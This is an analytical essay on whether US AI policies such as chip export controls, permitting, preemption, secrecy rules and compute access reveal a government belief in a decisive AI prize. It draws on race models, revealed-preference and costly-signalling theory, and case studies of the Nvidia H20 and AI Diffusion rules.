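# What export controls, permits, preemption, secrecy and compute access reveal about whether governments believe in a decisive AI prize

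## The claim of a decisive AI prize and the policies that might reveal belief in it

Governments influence artificial intelligence (AI) by funding it and by setting the terms on which private companies build it. They license chip exports, approve or refuse data centres, and decide which rules developers must follow. US officials often defend such policies by saying that the country is in a race, usually against China, and that much depends on winning. The strongest version of this claim is that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a lead that no rival can ever close.

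The claim of a decisive AI prize, taken at face value, would justify spending on the scale of a major war, and the United States spends far less than that on AI. Officials may not believe what they say, or their belief may show up in policies outside the budget. An export ban costs the treasury almost nothing, but a president who imposes one can lose a trade deal or the support of a powerful company. A president who accepts those losses may be acting on a belief in the prize. Looking for that belief first requires a definition that distinguishes it from ordinary enthusiasm about a useful technology.

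### A prize that rivals cannot match

A decisive prize is an advantage from advanced AI so large and lasting that rivals can no longer match the state that gains it. A government holds the prize belief if it thinks such a prize exists and that its own actions can win or lose it. The second condition is needed because a minister who expects a decisive prize, but thinks a few companies will determine who gets it whatever governments do, has no reason to shape policy around it.

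Three weaker beliefs lead officials to give speeches very similar to those of officials who believe in a decisive prize. An official may think that AI will make the economy much bigger, that it will make armies and intelligence agencies more effective, or that leading the field brings a country prestige, as landing on the Moon did. None of these beliefs implies that the winner stays ahead for good. For example, a country that adopts AI two years late loses two years of extra growth but then has the technology. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, separates such gains from a decisive prize. The fastest developer in each round collects a benefit b, and whoever completes the final step collects a far larger ultimate prize, B. The weaker beliefs concern only b. A policy's ordinary benefits are those a government gains even if there is no decisive prize, such as jobs,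 trade leverage or military advantage. They are the main rival explanation for any policy that looks like evidence of belief in the prize.

To be decisive, a lead has to last as well as be large. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was an enormous military advantage, but it lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. People who expect an AI lead to last longer usually argue that AI can speed up AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, but because progress accelerates sharply, AI takes about 15 of those months to reach the halfway point in capability. A competitor three months behind would therefore be only about halfway when the leader finished.

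Gan's numbers are illustrative, and they leave a gap in the argument for a decisive prize. If left alone, the competitor still finishes three months later. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use those three months to stop the follower, by sabotage, by military threat or by advancing so fast that the follower can't catch up. Anyone who claims there is a decisive prize is also claiming that this would happen.

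### What the prize does in models of a race

The prize matters to theorists because it changes how much danger competitors will accept. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the standard starting point. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e "enmity", and it measures how much more a team values its own success than a rival's.

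Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the gap only counts if the AI works, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Against that, the team runs an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop trimming when gain and cost are equal, and that happens at

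s = µ/(en),

or at full safety where the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team settles on s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halve the gap between winning and losing, and both teams choose full safety. Put five teams in the race with the gap back at 1, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Racing on these terms leaves every team worse off than if all were fully cautious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model, and its payoff formula gives two fully cautious teams with e = 1 an expected payoff of 1/2 each, compared with 1/4 each in equilibrium.

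Belief in a large prize does not always predict recklessness, however. Armstrong and colleagues find that when every team can see every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team (again with a ceiling of 1). A leader far enough ahead can therefore be careful even if the prize is huge. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence that being behind encourages risk-taking. In its simplified race game, participants who were behind were more likely to pick the unsafe option. So a government that believes in the prize and thinks it is comfortably ahead may behave quite differently from one that believes in it and thinks it is losing.

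More recent work tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from the prize. Gan models three AI companies, rather than states, competing for a commercial prize. When they race, they get through the takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch it to 69. The companies hurry both because they are competing and because each bears only part of the catastrophe risk its speed adds. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest before the other cause closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the figures are 69 and 44 percent. The contest's share is large partly because Gan set the contest's strength at whatever value would make the companies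 race at the assumed speed.

In all of these models, the prize is an assumption. The models show what a competitor would do if it faced such a prize, but they give no reason to think that it does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concedes that, on the racers' own assumptions, two powers developing artificial general intelligence face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. But it disputes those assumptions, arguing that the upside of winning may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. We don't need to settle that dispute to study what governments believe, because a government can act on a false belief as readily as on a true one.

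### What American officials have claimed

A text asserts a decisive prize only if it claims an advantage that is both very large and lasting. Most official American texts make a weaker claim.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan aims for faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, describe a race for "global dominance", and an opening quotation from President Trump calls for dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged". The signers expect whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and enjoy broad economic and military benefits. These are ordinary benefits, more modest than the decisive prize that the talk of dominance suggests. The signers also compare the contest to the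 space race, which the United States won without ending its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

Other passages in the plan fit badly with a belief in a decisive prize. The White House identifies slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, as the bottleneck to AI's full potential, which is how people talk about a technology like electricity or computers rather than a race with a finish line. It also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone, including Chinese laboratories, can download and modify. A widely used American model could become a global standard, but encouraging these releases is still odd if the government thinks the first state to reach the prize wins for good.

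Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went a little further at the launch. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes him as saying that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. Falling from first place would be a heavy loss, but Sacks did not say it would be permanent.

The Biden administration had also described a competition, but in more restrained language. In October 2024, President Biden warned in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that without action the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He used the word "decisive" for the edge that American institutions had sought from earlier technologies: radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. Rivals eventually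 acquired versions of all three. The memorandum repeatedly urges the country to keep renewing its lead in AI, and a lead that needs renewing is close to the opposite of a decisive prize.

Trump revoked that memorandum in June 2026, and its replacement comes closest to officially asserting that the prize exists. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". That phrase contains both parts of the definition, but it comes at the end of a statement of purpose, and the orders that follow are mostly about buying commercial AI faster, avoiding dependence on a single supplier, training staff and testing systems. A defence ministry would want all of that for any important technology. The memorandum doesn't explain why the advantage should endure, or how the United States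 would use it to keep rivals from catching up. In the accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026), White House officials described the aim more conventionally as maintaining "technological overmatch against every adversary".

Trump's own remarks that autumn are harder to interpret. On September 14, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), Trump dismissed the fear that AI will take over and destroy the world as a hoax, and said that the United States must not lose the AI race with China. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports the related argument that any slowdown would waste the American lead. Dismissing the fear is compatible with wanting to win the race, since an AI that poses no threat to humanity might still let one state overpower another. But the two positions are in tension, because the usual case for a decisive prize depends on AI systems of extraordinary power, and that power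 is also what alarms the people Trump was mocking.

Two weeks later Trump had moved closer to the vocabulary of that case, though not to its content. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 29 he ordered federal agencies to officially use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and repeated the claim that the technology will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact on safety controls and audits that does not limit how fast they develop the technology. By October 2, Trump had also rejected cooperation with Beijing on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

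The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is a claim about economic size. Britain industrialised first, but Germany and the United States caught up. Industrial states dominated unindustrialised ones for generations, but China in 2026 is hardly in that position. In his statements, Trump describes a race with very high stakes but does not say that its result would be permanent. He also has other plausible motives for making them. Basu traces his enthusiasm to the contest with China, but also to the building boom, the stock market, the attention of technology executives and a wish for a place in history. These are mostly ordinary benefits, along with a good deal of prestige.

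### Small budgets and cheap policies

The rhetoric would be easier to interpret if large sums of public money backed it. Congress does not pass a single AI budget. The money is spread across defence, energy, science and other agencies, so any total depends on what one counts, but the documents still give some idea of the ambition. Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for secure AI computing facilities and a national security test range, but the public text gives no sum and makes both depend on what Congress appropriates. The Action Plan directs the officials responsible for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing power, to build a "lean and sustainable" operation.

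Private funding is on a different scale. Basu cites a report from late September 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Biden had already noted in his memorandum that the recent shift in AI happened mostly outside government. A state whose companies can raise such sums may see little need to add its own money, whether or not it believes in a decisive prize.

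It can still change what those companies do. A lever is a government policy that alters the course of AI development mainly through rules, permissions or access and not through appropriated money. Five kinds matter most:

- Export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to rival countries.
- Faster permits let companies build data centres and power supplies sooner.
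- Preemption is federal law or action that overrides or blocks state law on the same matter, in this case the AI laws of individual states.
- Classification and other secrecy rules keep research findings and model designs away from foreign governments.
- Priority access to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, puts the government or its chosen developers at the front of the queue.

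Trump's administration has openly taken up most of these policies. The Action Plan includes stronger enforcement of chip controls and quicker permits for data centres. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order directed at state AI laws, Trump justified federal action by saying that AI leadership will promote American "dominance across many domains". The June 2026 memorandum adds help for companies guarding their technology and a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power. But Biden's memorandum had also called for streamlined permits, protection of AI secrets from foreign intelligence services and more computing capacity for agencies. Two administrations with very different rhetoric pursued several of the same policies, which is a first reason not to infer belief in a decisive prize from the existence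 of a policy alone.

Policy levers and spending overlap. A tax break needs no annual appropriation, but it reduces government revenue. One small example is the Action Plan's proposal for Treasury guidance that would let employers reimburse workers tax-free for AI training. The cost of a government loan depends largely on whether the borrower repays it. When a government buys a stake in a company, it spends money but gains an asset it may later sell at a profit. A rule can also depend on existing spending for its effect. The White House wants agencies with discretionary AI funds to consider a state's AI regulations and to limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. That puts pressure on state legislatures without a new federal law or appropriation, but only because there are already federal grants to withhold.

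## How a policy choice can reveal what a government believes

If a policy's ordinary benefits don't make up for what its makers lose by adopting it, something else must explain their decision, and belief in a decisive AI prize is one candidate. A single inequality makes this reasoning precise and shows where it can fail.

### The adoption inequality

Suppose a government weighs four things when it considers a policy. V is the value it places on winning the decisive prize, and Δp is how much it thinks the policy would raise its chance of winning. B is the policy's ordinary benefits (not the ultimate prize, for which *To regulate or not* used the same letter). C is the felt cost, the part of the policy's cost that falls on the people who decide it, in money, votes, lost bargains or lost support. The government adopts the policy if

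Δp·V + B > C.

Adoption therefore implies that

V > (C − B)/Δp,

and refusal implies that V is no greater than that amount.

Suppose a government sees a policy as costing $10 billion and bringing $8 billion in ordinary benefits, and expects it to raise its chance of winning the AI prize by one percentage point. If the government adopts the policy, that percentage point must be worth more than the remaining $2 billion to it, so the whole prize must be worth more than $200 billion. If the ordinary benefits were $12 billion instead, even a government that didn't believe in the prize would adopt the policy, so adoption wouldn't show that the government values the prize at all. If the government refused the policy in that case, no positive value for the prize could explain why. Either the observer has misjudged the cost or the ordinary benefits, or the government thinks the policy would hurt its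 chances of winning.

The $200 billion figure is very sensitive to error, because dividing by one percent multiplies every error by a hundred. If the ordinary benefits were really $7 billion, the bound would be $300 billion, and if they were $9 billion, it would be $100 billion. Nobody can estimate the dollar value of lost votes or a damaged negotiation that precisely. The bound is also low, at about a seventh of the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026. A state that no rival could ever match again would surely have gained more than a fraction of one company's value.

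Governments often choose between milder and stricter versions of a policy, and a stricter version they reject can supply an upper bound as well. Suppose the same government rejects a version that would cost a further $5 billion, net of ordinary benefits, and raise its chances by another half a percentage point. Half a point is then worth no more than $5 billion to it, so V is at most $1 trillion. Together the two choices place V between $200 billion and $1 trillion, if the guesses about Δp are right.

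Analysts of safety regulation have used this reasoning for decades to infer the value a government places on a human life. Gillette and Hopkins (1988) explain in *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life*, a report for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, that adopting a rule implies a minimum value and rejecting one implies a maximum. A 1980 rule on space heaters cost $70,000 for each life saved, so by adopting it the Consumer Product Safety Commission implied that a life was worth at least that much. A 1979 ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed cost $132 million for each life saved. If the Food and Drug Administration had rejected the ban, it would have implied that a life was worth less than $132 million.

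These readings hold only if agencies decide by strictly comparing costs with benefits, and Gillette and Hopkins warn that an implied value may be a by-product of quite different considerations. The cattle-feed ban looks like such a case. Taken literally, it implies a willingness to pay $132 million to save one life, when agencies that used explicit figures had been converging on $1 million to $2 million. A pattern across many decisions is more believable. A review of 132 federal decisions on cancer risks, which Gillette and Hopkins cite, found that four agencies tended to regulate vigorously when saving a life cost less than $2 million, but not when it cost much more. AI policy has far fewer comparable decisions.

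### Why a choice cannot separate belief from value

Even with perfect figures for costs and benefits, we can infer only the product Δp·V from the inequality. In the first example, adoption shows that the product exceeds $2 billion. The government might value the prize at a little over $200 billion and expect a gain of one percentage point, at $20 billion and expect slightly more than ten points, or at $20 trillion and expect slightly more than a hundredth of a point. Only the $20 trillion valuation looks like belief in a decisive prize. If a government thinks companies alone will determine the winner, its Δp is near zero and the product is tiny however large V is.

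Economists face a version of this problem in the theory of revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define people's preferences by what they choose, without referring to anything in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes his wish to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and adds that economists have largely not followed him. But later work showed how to construct a utility function, a numerical ranking of options, from a finite record of consistent choices, and economists use such functions to predict choices they have not yet observed.

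*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes one of the main objections to equating preference with choice. This objection, the argument from belief, is that one can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who doesn't know about the mistake will conclude that Sam likes wasabi and make bad predictions about Sam's next meal.

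To find out whether officials believe in an AI prize, we instead have to assume how much they care about winning it. That assumption can be wrong as easily as the one about Sam. An official who will leave office in two years may sincerely expect a decisive prize in ten and still give up very little for it. V would be small for that official because somebody else will be in charge when the prize arrives.

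Statements can also help with this. Beck describes the view that people's verbal reports are evidence of their preferences and beliefs, alongside their choices. For governments, the most useful reports are probably routine ones, such as a memo that explains to colleagues how a rule would slow a rival, and by how many months. Such a memo gives evidence about Δp that the rule alone does not. A campaign speech about winning the race gives little help with either quantity.

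### From a bound to a probability

An observer who is unsure about C, B and Δp can estimate how probable the policy would be if the government held the prize belief, and divide that by how probable it would be otherwise. The result is the likelihood ratio. Under the inequality, a government without the belief adopts a policy only if B exceeds C, while a government with the belief also adopts it when B falls short, as long as Δp·V covers the gap. The ratio is therefore large when the policy probably depends on Δp·V. It is close to 1 when ordinary benefits clearly exceed the felt cost, because both kinds of government would then adopt the policy.

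When a policy requires little sacrifice and is obviously useful for winning a decisive AI prize, failing to adopt it reveals more about a government's beliefs than adopting it does. Suppose 200 of 1,000 governments believe in the prize, and 90 percent of believers and 60 percent of the rest adopt such a policy. The adopters are then 180 believers and 480 non-believers, so learning that a government adopted the policy raises the chance that it believes from 20 percent to about 27 percent. Of the 340 governments that turn the policy down, 20 are believers, so learning that a government did so lowers the chance to about 6 percent.

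The pattern reverses for a costly policy. Suppose 3 percent of non-believers adopt it and only 30 percent of believers do, since even a believer may doubt that it will work. The adopters are then 60 believers and 24 non-believers, so the chance that an adopter is a believer is about 71 percent. Refusal lowers the estimate only from 20 percent to about 15, because most believers also refuse.

The ratios for two policies can be multiplied together only if, among believers and non-believers separately, governments that adopt one policy are no more likely than others to adopt the other. In that case, a second policy with the same ratio of 10 would raise the estimate from 71 percent to 96. But suppose the 24 non-believers adopted the first policy out of general hostility to China. They have the same motive for adopting the second, and perhaps 80 percent of them do, compared with 90 percent of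 the 60 believers. The adopters of both are then 54 believers and about 19 others, so the second policy raises the estimate only to 74 percent, a gain of three points instead of 25.

Real AI policies are correlated in this way. The Action Plan and Biden's memorandum each contain several policies that the same people chose at about the same time, with the same rival in mind. Five such policies are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to five. An observer who picks policies because they look like racing, and skips the ones a government dropped or never tried, will overstate the evidence further.

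### Costly signals and unintended disclosure

The idea that costly actions carry information owes much to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Spence modelled employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. One group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Education does not change what anybody produces, but each unit costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 1/2, counting effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached an education level of y*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers choose not to reach y* if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive workers choose to reach it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions and separates the two groups perfectly.

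A diploma sorts workers only because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost everybody the same, either both groups would buy it or neither would, and employers would learn nothing from a diploma, however expensive it was. Governments differ in what they expect to gain. An AI policy may cost a president who believes in the prize as much as a sceptical one, but only the believer can weigh Δp·V against that cost. A lavish international summit on AI is also expensive, but if it brings nobody closer to the prize, paying for it doesn't show whether a government believes in the prize.

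In Spence's model, employers learn after a while how productive their recruits are and correct their view of what education indicates. People who study governments rarely get such a check. Archives and memoirs may eventually show what an administration believed, but often decades later, and they leave much open to dispute. Probabilities like 0.3 and 0.03 therefore remain judgements, and reasonable people's estimates can differ severalfold.

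Scholars of international relations adapted Spence's idea to the problem of making threats and promises believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two methods. A leader can sink costs by committing resources up front, for example by mobilising troops. Or a leader can tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through, typically punishment by domestic audiences. A president who promises voters that the country will win the AI race ties hands, at least loosely. Making the promise requires no immediate sacrifice, so it is weak evidence until the president has to give something up to keep it.

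Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more types. A government incurs reducible costs now but can recover them by following through. Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not anyone challenges the government. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but Quek estimates that keeping the weapons there costs roughly $260 million a year for each base, and it also exposes the United States to the risk of accidents. Many AI policies resemble the upkeep more than the construction. A trade restriction imposes costs every year it stays in force, and the government can usually lift it. Keeping it is therefore a new choice each year, and that choice reveals more about what the government believes if the costs have risen.

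Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. High-cost signals of all four types improved credibility, but low-cost signals were more credible than free ones only when the costs were reducible. The experiments measured what convinces an audience, and audiences can be wrong. Still, the result fits the inequality, since ordinary benefits can easily cover a small cost.

Fearon's leaders want to be believed, but an action can also reveal a belief unintentionally. Spence noted that a person acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling". The distinction matters because persuading people is itself a benefit. A government may adopt a harsh policy to convince Beijing, an ally or its own voters that it is determined, and it would gain from that impression even if there were no prize. That gain belongs in B, where it weakens the inference that the government believes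 in the prize. Governments can also have reasons to hide the belief. If racing makes an opponent more likely to race, as *Against racing to AGI* argues, a government that believes in the prize may prefer to pass off its policies as routine industrial strategy.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined how policymakers can credibly reveal and assess intentions in AI. It notes that AI companies may have different incentives from their home state. A company's expensive bet on reaching superintelligence first is therefore poor evidence of what its government believes. A sacrifice that officials made without expecting outsiders to notice would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom learn of such sacrifices.

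### Whose belief is it?

The argument so far assumes that a government is one decision-maker with one set of beliefs. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, attacked this assumption. Allison observed that foreign policy analysts tend to reason that if a nation did something, it must have had a goal that made the act sensible. The adoption inequality formalises the same reasoning. Allison proposed two other ways to explain what governments do. In one, policies are the output of large organisations following their standard procedures. In the other, policies result from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power, and may be something none of them intended.

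Allison's examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On October 4, American officials who suspected that there were Soviet missiles in western Cuba decided to send a U-2 spy plane over the area. It took ten days to complete a successful flight, partly because the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force were quarrelling over whose pilots should fly it. Anyone who read the delay as a national choice might have concluded that Washington was not very worried. Later, President Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to think. Allison concluded from the place where a destroyer boarded the first ship that the Navy had not moved the line, but admitted that parts of the reconstruction were speculative.

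An AI rule could come about in a similar way. Suppose a commerce official supports it to protect domestic manufacturers, a defence official supports it to weaken a rival's army, and a White House adviser supports it because of the decisive prize. None of them could have pushed it through alone, so a value of V calculated from the outcome would not reflect the beliefs of any one of them.

The most useful reply comes from Bendor and Hammond (1992), who point out in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that Allison's account of bargaining largely neglects the executive branch's hierarchy. A president appoints the senior officials, usually picks people with similar views, and can dismiss them, so the president often doesn't need to bargain with them. But subordinates gain leverage when they have allies outside the executive, especially in Congress, or when they know more than the president. A president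 who takes an interest can reduce this knowledge gap by learning about the issue and seeking other sources of advice. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study of several models of presidential control, in which bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and close aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it.

This suggests looking for the beliefs of whoever could have stopped the policy and chose not to, rather than those of "the government" as a whole. If a president personally imposes a rule over the objections of a department or a powerful company, the inequality applies to one person, and the inference is about as sound as it can be. If a middle-ranking office issues the rule under a standing procedure, Allison's account of organisational routine probably explains it better. Legislation is harder still to interpret. The argument from hierarchy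 does not help there, because members of Congress do not work for one another and hundreds of them can vote for the same bill for different reasons.

Bendor and Hammond also separate two kinds of disagreement that Allison ran together. Officials may want different things, or they may want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Two advisers can both believe in the prize while one thinks that selling chips to China would speed it up and the other thinks that the sales would keep it dependent. They agree about V but disagree about whether a ban's Δp is positive or negative. A president who sides with the second adviser and allows the sales has not revealed any doubt about the prize.

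An analyst can also describe how a government behaves without claiming to know what its officials believe. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) studied how California's Division of Highways chose freeway routes. He inferred a rule that the organisation behaved as if it were following, and tested whether political factors influenced the routes. Such a rule may predict the next decision even if nobody in the organisation ever thought in those terms. The claim that the United States acts as if there were a decisive prize is weaker than the claim that its leaders believe in one, but it may be the strongest claim the evidence can support when many people shaped a policy.

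### Four questions to ask of each policy

Reliable figures for C, B and Δp are unavailable for nearly every AI policy, but it is often possible to tell whether each is large or small. It helps to ask who bears the cost, what else explains the policy, whether it targets frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), and whether the government keeps it when it conflicts with another goal.

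When a policy costs a company $10 billion in sales, the president feels the loss only so far as the company can retaliate, through lobbying, donations, job cuts in contested states or a public quarrel. The president hardly feels even enormous losses that fall on foreigners, unorganised groups or a future administration. Conversely, a policy with a trivial economic cost can split the president's own party, and adopting it is then stronger evidence of what the president believes than the economic cost suggests.

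One way to judge what else could explain a policy is to imagine a government that sees AI as only a useful technology. If that government would probably have done the same, the likelihood ratio is near 1. The real government's treatment of other industries is a good guide to what the imagined one would do. A cabinet that cuts regulation for every industry reveals little about its view of AI by cutting it for AI companies too.

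A government that believes in a decisive prize cares most about the AI systems that might win it. A policy that helps all computing or all construction may slightly raise the chance of winning, but most of its benefits are unrelated to the prize. Rules that single out the most powerful chips, the largest training runs or the few leading laboratories fit the belief more closely. They still do not prove it, because an army that expects only a temporary advantage from advanced AI would want rules aimed at much the same things.

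Conflicts with other goals are often the most revealing, because they change the felt cost of a policy that is already in force. The policy in the earlier example has a felt cost of $10 billion and ordinary benefits of $8 billion, and it raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. If a trading partner offers concessions worth $30 billion in return for dropping it, the felt cost of keeping it rises to $40 billion. A government that refuses the offer must value the prize at more than $3.2 trillion. A government that accepts either values the prize at no more than that or has decided that the policy does less to win the prize than it once thought.

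## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China, tightened the restrictions, dropped some of them under protest and sold exceptions to others for a share of the revenue. The controls cost Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, billions of dollars in sales, and keeping them means refusing China something it wants in trade talks. Because the controls have so often conflicted with other goals, it is useful to look at when the government kept them and when it relaxed them.

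### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its regulations set performance thresholds, and companies need a licence to send chips above them to certain countries. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 carries out about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit operations, because it can do twice as many of them each second.

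Manufacturers can design chips to fall just under a threshold. The 2022 rules covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 chip, called the result the A800 and kept selling to China. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of link speed, which brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of a little under 2,400 but very fast memory, which helps it run trained models.

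How much a licence requirement restricts trade depends on how officials treat the applications. They refuse nearly all of them under a presumption of denial, while an applicant who meets the conditions has a real chance under case-by-case review. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Chip factories anywhere then needed a licence to send those developers the chips they had ordered.

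The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad, such as chips from a factory in Taiwan, if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or were made in a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools and design software, so the US government can block a sale between two foreign companies.

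Other controls depend on who the customer is and what the chips are for. Since November 2023, a company based in China or with a Chinese parent has needed a licence for advanced chips, even if it receives them in another country. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026 because many thought the requirement had lapsed along with a later rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

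### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

Three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the reasoning behind export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

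A government that believes in a decisive AI prize would want the largest lead it could get, because if the first state to finish wins for good, every additional month of lead makes it more likely to finish first. In conventional military competition, an army needs better equipment than its opponent's, but beyond some point extra superiority adds little.

The rest of the speech fits the belief less well. Sullivan placed AI in one of three families of important technology, alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and called leadership in each a national security imperative. Hardly anyone expects a lead in clean energy to leave other countries permanently unable to catch up. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. That example supports restricting technology to weaken an army, a reason that applies to conventional weapons such as tanks as much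 as to AI.

The rules of October 7, 2022 also had a military justification. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules applied to commercial buyers as well as the army, but officials could defend that breadth on the grounds that Chinese companies may pass technology to the military. A government that didn't believe in a decisive prize might well have accepted that argument, so the rules are some evidence of the belief, but a likelihood ratio of 2 seems more reasonable than one of 10.

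Biden's last chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious. Issued by BIS in January 2025, it would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. It also covered the weights of some AI models and set security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A government that expected computing power to decide a permanent contest would want to ration it this way, to stop a rival from getting around direct export bans by buying through third countries.

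However, Biden's officials published the rule a week before they left office, and companies did not have to comply until May. The next administration would have to deal with the anger of allies and chip companies. Biden's officials gave up almost nothing by adopting the rule, so its adoption is weaker evidence of their beliefs than its scope suggests. Trump's officials did have to deal with that anger, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. That decision is only weak evidence against belief in a decisive AI prize, since an official could hold that belief and still worry that rationing chips would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers.

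### The H20 ban and its price

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use, equal to about a tenth of its $44 billion revenue. It also lost $2.5 billion of H20 sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. The charge covers only goods that Nvidia had already made or ordered, so it understates what a lasting ban would cost.

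Other American suppliers have also lost money when Washington restricted their Chinese customers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, estimates that the affected suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value. It uses an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price that the wider market's movements would predict, and attributes the difference to the news. The suppliers' profitability and employment also fell. A revised version by Crosignani, Silva and colleagues also reports an effect on bank lending.

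The $130 billion is better understood as an initial shock than a lasting loss. A follow-up study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, finds that the suppliers' share prices later recover, perhaps because selling pressure fades. The estimate also covers controls on Chinese companies in general, so only part of it concerns AI chips.

Crosignani and colleagues find no sign that the controls moved supply chains back to the United States or to friendly countries. Export controls also take customers away from the companies they affect, whereas tariffs usually benefit some domestic producers. Jobs and protectionism therefore explain the controls less well than they explain most trade policy. This makes the controls somewhat better evidence of a security motive, though that motive need not be belief in a decisive prize.

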